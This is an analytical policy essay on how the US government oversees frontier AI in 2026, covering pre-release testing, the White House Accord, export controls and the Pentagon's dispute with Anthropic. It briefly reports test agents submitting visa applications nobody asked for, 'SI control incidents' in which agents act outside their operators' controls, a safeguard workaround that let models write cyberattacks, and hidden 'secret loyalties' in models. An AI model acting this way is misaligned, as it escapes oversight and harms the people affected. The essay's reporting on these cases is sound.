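In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a race to superintelligence using the usual assumptions behind one. They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. From this they conclude that a race would raise the risks of great-power war, loss of control over the systems and damage to liberal democracy. War would become more likely because a state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage would have a strong motive to attack before that happened.

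They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it is confident that the other will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. To illustrate how much confidence in the other side matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that mutual restraint is worth 4 to each side, a race between both is worth 1, and holding back while the other side races is worth 0. Let *p* be the probability that the other side holds back.

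- If racing alone is worth 3, restraint has an expected value of 4*p* and racing has 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Restraint is better once *p* is above one half.
- If racing alone is worth 5, racing has an expected value of 4*p* + 1. That is always more than 4*p*, so trust makes no difference.

Inspections that raise *p* can therefore stop a race in the trust dilemma but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's hope for cooperation depends on leaders in both countries believing that a country that wins alone might lose control of what it built. Trump seems to value winning alone much more highly than such leaders would. CoinGape reported that he said "Whoever wins AI wins" in September 2026.

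Researchers have continued this argument. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to examine whether self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. It also cites a dispute about MAIM, the deterrence scheme associated with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). In that dispute, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out changes the scheme would need in order to deter anyone.

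### Would it give too few people too much power?

Aschenbrenner replies that private control would be worse. He argues that if superintelligence is going to be the most powerful weapon in the world, a chief executive should not command it. Democratic governments have courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders, and these checks have lasted for hundreds of years. He says the AI labs' special governance structures collapsed at their first test.

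This assumes the old checks would still work on a government that had superintelligence. Many of them work because a ruler needs other people's cooperation. Aschenbrenner himself says that a chief executive planning a coup would not need the lab's employees, because AI would have automated most of their jobs by then. A president who controlled the project would not need them either, and perhaps eventually would not need parts of the army and civil service.

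Forethought adds that a single project would remove the outsiders best placed to notice abuse. Rival developers have the expertise to detect a "secret loyalty", a hidden tendency in a model to serve a particular person or group, and a commercial reason to expose it. Without rivals, the project would also be under less pressure to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would fall further behind. And it would probably be closer to the president, who would not have to divide limited attention among several projects.

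Careful design could reduce these dangers. For example, the government could limit the project to initial training and safety testing, and require it to share slightly weaker models with private companies that would adapt and sell them. Forethought worries that officials could drop such rules once the project became very powerful, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive.

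Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, though it says nobody should be confident either way. It assumes that several developers would stay close enough in ability to check one another. If one company pulled far ahead, power would become concentrated even without a merger. The conclusion also depends on the chance of a disaster from misaligned AI, which Forethought puts below 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher might accept more political danger in exchange for a centralised project that could stop development, if they also believed it would do so.

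Much of the political debate is about whether people trust the government or AI companies less. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that a weapon of mass destruction cannot be left to oligarchs. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer regards calls for nationalization as a reaction that every major technological revolution eventually provokes.

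An international project would divide the power among several governments. *The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, 2026) examines this option. One version, the "Intelsat model", treats AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon, according to Forethought's podcast on the series. Voting rules could prevent any one member from using the system alone, as long as the country hosting the machines obeyed them.

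### How far the Manhattan Project comparison goes

The Manhattan Project is a fairly good comparison for how governments start to take a new technology seriously. In 1939, Albert Einstein wrote to the president about a possible atomic bomb, but the full effort began only in December 1941. Before that, Aschenbrenner notes, Enrico Fermi had waited months for $6,000 to support his research.

The case for a state-run project is much weaker on money. At its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP, which would be about $100 billion today. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, investors had committed roughly that much each year to Stargate, a single data-centre venture. A state project would have to buy out, join or push aside investors who are already paying.

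The atomic bomb also had no civilian customers, whereas businesses and public services already rely on AI products. Aschenbrenner expects civilian uses of superintelligence to come later, much as Boeing built bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. But AI's civilian products came first, and a state running the project would have to keep them available or withdraw them.

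The government also faces many developers. Even if it merged all the American ones, it would have no control over the Chinese companies that publish their weights. Models are easier to copy than bombs, because a thief can take the weights and leave the original in place.

Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project while it was under way, and passed the Atomic Energy Act only in 1946, after the United States had used the bomb. Aschenbrenner does not want to repeat that secrecy, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's main officials. Private companies still help make components for American nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. Aschenbrenner admits that his joint venture would be far more privately run, so his plan differs from the nuclear example in who holds the weapon.

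Kim prefers the example of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). In 1921 the car maker Henry Ford tried to buy government factories and lease a dam on the Tennessee River. Congress turned him down, and later created the TVA to expand public control of electricity. Following this example in AI would mean a larger public role in computing capacity, power and data. The example is more useful as a guide to owning data centres than to deciding which models are safe.

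### One dangerous model under five arrangements

An American developer is testing a model two months before its planned release. Given only the name of a power company, the model finds a way into the software that controls the grid and writes an attack that would cut off electricity. The staff repeat the test and get the same result.

If the government is only a customer, the company's staff and managers learn of a model's dangers first, and officials depend on being told. According to Ya Libnan, Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely. Only the company can halt the work. It may well do so, as when Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, but it can also decide that a competitor is too close for it to stop. A rogue employee could misuse the model,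 and so could any customer who got past its safeguards after release.

A research partner hears about the result if the shared work includes that kind of test, but a team using the model to study fusion might never see it. The partner can withdraw its data and computing time, but the developer can continue with its own. If the agreement gives government scientists a copy of the model, they could misuse it too.

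If the state acts only as a supervisor, the developer must report the result, and an evaluator working inside the company may already have seen it. Officials can delay the release or stop further training, and warn the power company. They could abuse this position by keeping the software flaw secret for an intelligence agency, or by treating a friendly company more gently than its rival. But they do not need a copy of the weights to do their job, so they could not easily launch the attack themselves.

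A state that owns shares but has no board seat may learn no more than other shareholders. It can halt the release only if its shares carry a veto that covers it, and the delay would reduce the value of its investment. Officials who learn of the result could trade on it. According to CBS News, Trump cited the risk of insider-trading charges as a reason to be cautious about buying into Nvidia.

A state that runs the project itself learns the test results immediately and can stop the model immediately, because the people running the test work for it. But the same chain of command can order an attack using the model. The state holds the weights and can switch off the safeguards, and no outside company keeps a record of what it asks the model to do. If the project is secret, the power company and most of Congress may never hear of the test results. Supervising a company's project would let the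 state stop the model without giving it the model to use. The case for running the project itself is strong only if companies cannot be made secure even with the government's help, or if they refuse to obey a lawful order to stop.

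## How does the US government see models before release?

Congress has not required pre-release testing, so American officials usually rely on developers to show them frontier models voluntarily before release. A civilian standards office ran the tests at first. In 2026 the White House gave the central decision to an intelligence agency and began to influence who else gets early access.

### Testing agreements since 2024

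OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the Commerce Department's AI institute, now called CAISI, evaluate their major models before and after release. Tillipman (2026) reports in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined by May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models.

The original agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented a new executive order. A joint assessment of Kimi K3 by CAISI and the UK's AISI appeared in July, but Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, so its release is little evidence that officials would publish results for American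 ones.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under Section 3, a group of agencies had 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and to work with developers to design a voluntary framework for showing models to the government. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were mainly responsible for this work.

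A model that passes a certain threshold on the test is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The phrase could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether each model passes it, or both. Tillipman takes it to include the decision on each model. The NSA also spies on foreign networks, so it has reasons both to want software flaws repaired and to want them left open.

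The threshold concerns only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. The order sets no deadline for the answer, and officials share their assessments "as appropriate", so the developer has no right to see the reasoning. Tillipman points out that the NSA director does not have to wait for a request. Officials could presumably label a model whose developer never approached them, if they had a way to test it.

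If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". Many descriptions of the order wrongly give this as 30 days before public release. If a developer plans to admit partners on 1 October and the public on 15 November, government access could begin on 1 September, 30 days before partner access and 75 days before public release. The 30 days is a maximum, so a single day would also satisfy the text. The order does not fix the length of the partner stage either.

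The order also does not define "access". Officials might use the model through an interface, with or without its safeguards, or receive a copy of the weights. The order requires suitable protection for confidential information and intellectual property, and precautions against insider threats, but leaves the details to the framework.

Officials and developers are then to "collaborate" in choosing the trusted partners, with the stated purpose of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. Under another section, CISA is to help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

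Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The disclaimer applies only to that section, and Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, without relying on Section 3. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

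The draft that circulated in May had a 90-day access period. According to Tillipman, the White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony but cancelled it hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. Trump signed the 30-day version twelve days later. Thirty days is plenty of time to run an existing test, but probably not to build a new one if a model beats all the existing tests, since AISI needed five months to build its hardest range.

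### GPT-5.6 and the choice of partners

The government influenced a release before the framework existed. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners instead of the public. The company said officials had asked for this after it showed them its plans and the model's capabilities, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

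OpenAI's statements are good evidence that the government made the request and that the request changed the launch, but they don't show that officials could have enforced it. OpenAI agreed, so outsiders don't know what would have happened if it had refused. It had an obvious reason to be careful, because the action against Anthropic had come only two weeks earlier.

It is also unclear who chose the partners. OpenAI said that it had shared their participation with the government, which could mean no more than sending officials a list. In July, CNBC's unnamed sources claimed that officials were dictating the lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The administration calls participation voluntary, as does the White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), but officials could still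 pick the partners even if developers are free not to take part.

The companies run Glasswing and Daybreak themselves. This has advantages, because they know what their models can do, can write conditions into a contract, and can close the account of a partner that breaks those conditions. But they may favour large customers over a small water company that needs the help more. Officials may know better which utilities matter most and which applicants foreign spies have infiltrated.

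When companies choose who gets early access, an organisation that Anthropic turns down can try OpenAI, but if the same officials shape both companies' lists, one refusal could shut it out of both. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines officials giving one political party early access before an election and denying it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but secret lists would make it hard to detect.

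Early access helps defenders only if someone fixes the flaws they find. If twenty partners scan the same widely used program with the same model, they may send the program's maker twenty reports of the same flaw while a more serious one goes unfixed. The order therefore required the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse by 2 July, with companies taking part voluntarily. Its job is to coordinate the scanning, check that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches.

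A week after that deadline, the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how agencies would pay for the clearinghouse. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. The Service also warned that sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. A database of unrepaired flaws would be especially valuable to them.

### The framework is still secret

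The framework was due on 1 August. Three days earlier, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed basic questions still open, including how the review would work and what counted as a frontier model. An official then said the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026).

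The White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It appears not to have been released by early December.

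The government has good reason to keep part of the scheme secret. If it published its test questions and scoring rules, developers could train their models to perform well or badly on them, and attackers might learn new methods. Tillipman accepts this, but objects to secrecy about the standard itself and about any way to challenge a designation. The order's wording supports her, since it calls for a classified test but describes the framework only as voluntary. Giving developers a right to reply, or officials a time limit, would not help attackers.

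### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pledge. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

The AI Responsibility Accord mainly covers how companies monitor their own models. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control. The signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed on dates for each layer, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

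| What the companies promised | Date agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from getting into other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls and fixes faults | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
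| An independent committee of the board that oversees the team and the auditor | "Aim to" have it meet by 31 January 2027 |

The dates make the pledge easier to check, but it has no legal force. Trump calls the Accord "morally binding", and its text says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". In December, the parties had still not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls are supposed to monitor, according to a Semafor report relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

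The auditor and the internal team report to the company's board, so officials might learn of a problem only if the company chose to tell them. The signatories also promise to meet regularly and set standards together, which could expose them to antitrust claims. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. President Biden obtained similar voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023.

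The Accord fills one gap in the executive order, whose 30 days of access come just before a release. The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing models internally, so pre-release access might have come too late to prevent it. Controls during training and testing could have helped.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. It has no laboratory. It is meant to coordinate federal policy and to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. It is also meant to consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure operators, according to the Financial Express'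 *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026).

The 120 days began on 15 October, when the force adopted its charter, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The report is therefore due on 12 February 2027, or on 1 February if counted from the announcement. The force has not published it. At its first meeting, the force commissioned the president's science advisers to write a separate study of cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The members discussed no new laws or rules, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites.

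Clayton has to both promote and oversee American AI. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in the Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). He argues that leading the field will help the country deal with the dangers. This may be true of threats from rivals, but it is less convincing for accidents inside American companies, where haste is part of the problem.

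So far the force has been toughest on accidents. Agents that Anthropic was testing between May and August submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. According to MeriTalk (2026), Clayton said officials immediately told the company to help those affected repair their systems and to prevent a recurrence. He wants the government to be "the cop on the beat". The force is considering whether to make incident reports mandatory, and Michael is building the system that would receive them.

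The official advice on incidents is voluntary for now. On 16 October, CAISI (since renamed CAISSI to include "Super Intelligence"), the NSA and CISA published ten practices for companies that train or test agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains their new term, "SI control incident", for when an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and so gets around its operator's controls. If an outsider uses planted instructions to trick an agent into an attack, that is not primarily a control incident. A mandatory reporting rule that adopted this definition would therefore need another category for hijacked agents.

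### After the midterm elections

The Democrats' victory in November has not yet changed the rules, because the new Congress does not sit until January 2027. The executive order still applies, and the dates agreed on 3 December came from the same administration and the same voluntary pledge. But the victory has changed the prospects for a law. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. He also sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress and whistleblower protection might attract enough support to override a veto. Strong limits on releases would be much harder to pass.

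Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft AI safety bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would apply only to the largest developers. These developers would have to test models for serious risks and publish safety plans, and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review them. An evaluator who found an imminent danger of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to tell the department.

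The government could block a model only if officials could foresee that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

The bill would therefore put duties on Anthropic and protect it from officials. Having a public threshold and a judge would address much of the complaint about secret decisions. But $1 billion is a high threshold, and Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents recently disclosed by the leading labs has reached it. The bill would also override some state laws on AI safety.

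### Too weak or too strong?

Some critics worry that the current scheme is not binding. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if a major developer stays out, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to reveal a danger. In addition, if NSA testers found that a model could shut down a power grid, Section 3 of the order would let them tell the developer but not delay the release.

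Others say that the government is already licensing models without admitting it. The Center for American Progress argues that officials set the standard, influence who gets early access and decide when the public can use the model, all without authority from Congress. It fears that an administration could approve one company's model and hold back a rival's, or secretly demand changes to a model's answers. Conner wrote both the Center's article and the October one, so the two are not independent, but the libertarian Cato Institute makes a similar complaint.

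Tillipman explains how both criticisms can be true. A government that cannot order a company to take part can still put pressure on it, because the government is a very large customer. For example, an agency could score bids for an AI service out of 100 and give 10 points to companies that have put their models through the government's review. A company that declined the review would start 10 points behind. The agency could later make the review a condition of bidding. Something similar happened with FedRAMP, a security review for cloud services, which began as official guidance, became a practical requirement for federal sales and was then written into law.

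Such conditions can also reach companies that never deal with the government directly, because contractors build other firms' models into their products and pass federal terms on to their suppliers. Tillipman made this forecast in June, before officials had finished the framework, and agencies may not follow the pattern. But they have a strong incentive to, since few could test a frontier model themselves and none wants to be blamed for buying a dangerous one.

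The administration argues that cooperation protects the country without slowing its companies. Its fact sheet contrasts this with what it calls the Biden administration's "top-down" regulation. The argument has some merit, because a voluntary scheme can start quickly and officials can change it as models improve, whereas a statute might set a threshold that is out of date within a year. Developers welcomed the order. Altman said it "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step. Their support may be sincere, but they also expected to help write the terms, and backing a voluntary scheme is a good way to argue against a compulsory one.

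The critics agree more than they appear to. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and wants Congress to grant that power with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Tillipman would have CAISI publish a common method and accredit outside testers, while the NSA supplied the secret threat information. Either plan would improve on the present arrangement by making the government's power both firmer and easier to challenge.

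### What outsiders can check

Anyone can read the executive order and compare a company's announcements with the date its model became available, which is how the public knows about GPT-5.6. But the order does not require the government to publish a list of covered models or trusted partners, so outsiders depend on companies and unnamed officials to identify them. Outsiders also cannot tell how often the government has asked for a delay, or whether a developer that agreed to one felt free to refuse.

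The government could safely release some of this information, such as how many models it had assessed, how long each assessment took and how many delays it had requested, without describing any attacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that people should not have to accept the outputs of high-stakes AI solely on trust in institutions.

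The Accord will be somewhat easier to follow. By the end of January, observers should be able to see whether each company has named an auditor and whether its board committee has met. The auditor's terms will matter more than the appointment, because the auditor may be unable to tell the public what it most needs to know if the company can set the scope and redact the findings, as OpenAI could with METR's inquiry.

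## Can a government stop a model or force a developer to serve it?

The testing arrangements are voluntary, but the US government also has compulsory powers, and in 2026 it used several of them against Anthropic. In March the Pentagon shut the company out of defence work after it refused to drop two limits on military use. In June the Commerce Department restricted two of its models, and they went offline for all users worldwide. This showed that the government can stop a model, at least for a while. It has not yet forced a developer to supply a model on terms the developer rejects, and its legal powers to do that look much weaker.

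### The letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed an is-informed letter to Anthropic. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement on one named company without a public rule. This one required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It treated remote access as a transfer and applied to every foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

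Press reports attributed the letter to a warning from another American company, which had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anyone who used this workaround could get the models to find zero-days and write working attacks.

In principle, Americans could keep using both models. But Anthropic said it could not block only foreign persons at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. An online service typically has a customer's email address, payment details and approximate location, but not their citizenship. A hospital in Ohio might use one account for 200 staff, a few of them foreign nationals. If the usual deemed-export rules applied, Anthropic would need a licence to serve a French radiologist there unless she had permanent residency, so it would have to ask about immigration status as well as citizenship.

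On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The department withdrew the letter on 30 June, after a fix, ending restrictions that had lasted 18 days.

The letter worked quickly as an emergency measure, but it also cut off many American customers it did not legally cover. Officials could probably have avoided some of this by giving Anthropic time to separate those customers from the rest.

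### Is access to a model an export?

The letter relied on two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the section of the Export Administration Regulations on military intelligence, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

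Mayer Brown calls the use of these provisions unprecedented. BIS had previously treated weights or source code as controllable, but not the model itself. The regulations define controlled "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not name that item. The department might answer that a model which writes working attack code supplies such information. That argument would apply better to a model's dangerous answers than to the whole model, since most of its answers are harmless.

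The claim that remote access is an export is also doubtful. BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover merely using cloud software or renting computing capacity, and its opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 were still on its website in June. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. The bill is only moderate evidence, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power an agency already claims. The rule that took effect in November 2026 concerns rented computing power, so it does not settle whether sending questions to a model counts as an export.

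The third difficulty is that the letter covered every foreign person everywhere, while the military-intelligence section names particular countries. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. Officials could add that a Chinese agency would be unlikely to sign up under its own name. But that risk is a weak justification for a licence requirement that also covers a lawyer in Toronto.

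Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The withdrawal may have left the court with nothing to decide. The Export Control Reform Act also makes such challenges harder by excluding the ordinary route for reviewing agency decisions. A company can still argue that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution, but not merely that their decision was unreasonable.

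BIS could avoid some of these problems by publishing a rule. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category on the control list, 0Y521, with technical thresholds that apply to all developers. Companies would then know in advance which abilities worried the government. The rule would not solve the problem of checking users' nationality, and it could not recall weights that a developer had already released.

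### Anthropic's two refusals

The Pentagon dispute began over contract terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision.

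In autumn 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" as a condition of a new deployment. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called the concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers did not raise them and would never hold a veto over his department.

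The two positions differ most on uses that the law doesn't cover. Suppose the Pentagon could legally buy the location records of millions of Americans and have Claude work out who had attended which protests. Anthropic's terms would not permit this, but a contract for "all lawful uses" would permit it until Congress or a court prohibited it.

An incident early in 2026 added to the mistrust. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an Anthropic executive asked another contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports in the court record identified as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

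On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. A supply-chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it lets agencies exclude the supplier's products. Amodei publicly refused two days later.

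On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He also announced that Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the changeover. This is the closest the government has come to ordering a developer to serve it. Neither announcement cited a law that would allow this, and Amodei had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

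### One word in each statute

Hegseth made two formal designations in early March under different statutes. Anthropic challenged them in separate courts, winning in California and losing in Washington.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
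| Court and date | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the government, 2–1 |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic's criticism | The contract dispute caused the exclusion |
| Due process | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | A hearing afterwards was enough |
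| Less intrusive measures | The Pentagon showed no sign of having considered any | The Pentagon could reasonably choose a "clean break" |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin held that Congress had aimed section 3252 at covert acts, such as hidden malicious code. A supplier that openly insists on its contract terms is not an "adversary" trying to "subvert" a system. The government had also retreated from its main factual claim, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation. The company cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems.

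Other evidence made the official explanation look like a pretext. The risk assessment was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. Pentagon rules assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, according to news reports in the record, the National Security Agency began using the company's Mythos model.

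Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with the company. But the judgment did not require anyone to buy Claude, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned the broader wording of section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates how the product works by training Claude to decline certain tasks. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt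 the company's "noble intentions" but held that its motive was irrelevant.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court judges appear to be divided over Pentagon's legal dispute* (2026). She argued in her dissent that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so cover only subversive or deceptive acts. Similarly, a shop notice against "stealing, damaging or otherwise interfering with" the goods would not forbid a customer to pick up a tin. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, makes a related criticism, that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

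The majority's reading could apply to many suppliers. The National Law Review points out that a software company that can cut off customers for not paying, or send them updates, might now count as a risk. The statute requires the Pentagon to find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. These conditions could limit the power, but the court applied them leniently. It accepted that checking Claude's uses system by system would have been slow, costly and uncertain. It also doubted that the label had done much harm, since Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion.

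Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, makes the best case for the Pentagon. He argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations when it reserves control over lawful uses of an essential tool. A commander would reasonably want to know in advance whether a model will refuse an order. That is a strong reason to buy a different model, but a weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude to write ordinary software for the Pentagon, where neither of the disputed uses would arise.

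### Can both judgments stand?

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions, because the word "adversary" implies a hostile motive and "any person" does not. This explains how Anthropic could win under one statute and lose under the other, but not why the two courts reached different findings on free speech after examining largely the same events. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit saw no connection between the criticism and the government's actions, because the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of public advocacy on AI safety.

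Lin and the D.C. Circuit also emphasised different facts about how Claude's limits work. Lin described the Pentagon's usage policy as purely contractual. Anthropic cannot enforce it technically and cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do. The D.C. Circuit stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into the model. Both descriptions can be true, since a model can be trained to refuse some requests while a contract forbids others.

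The section 4713 order remains in force. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend it during the case because the court was unwilling to manage the Pentagon's supply of AI in the middle of a military conflict. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also reconsidered the designation and upheld it in early June. The order keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, but it does not bar Anthropic from the whole federal government. Its exact scope is unclear. For example, a contractor whose payroll software contains Claude may not know whether that counts as using it to perform a contract, and some contractors may drop Anthropic's products entirely to be safe.

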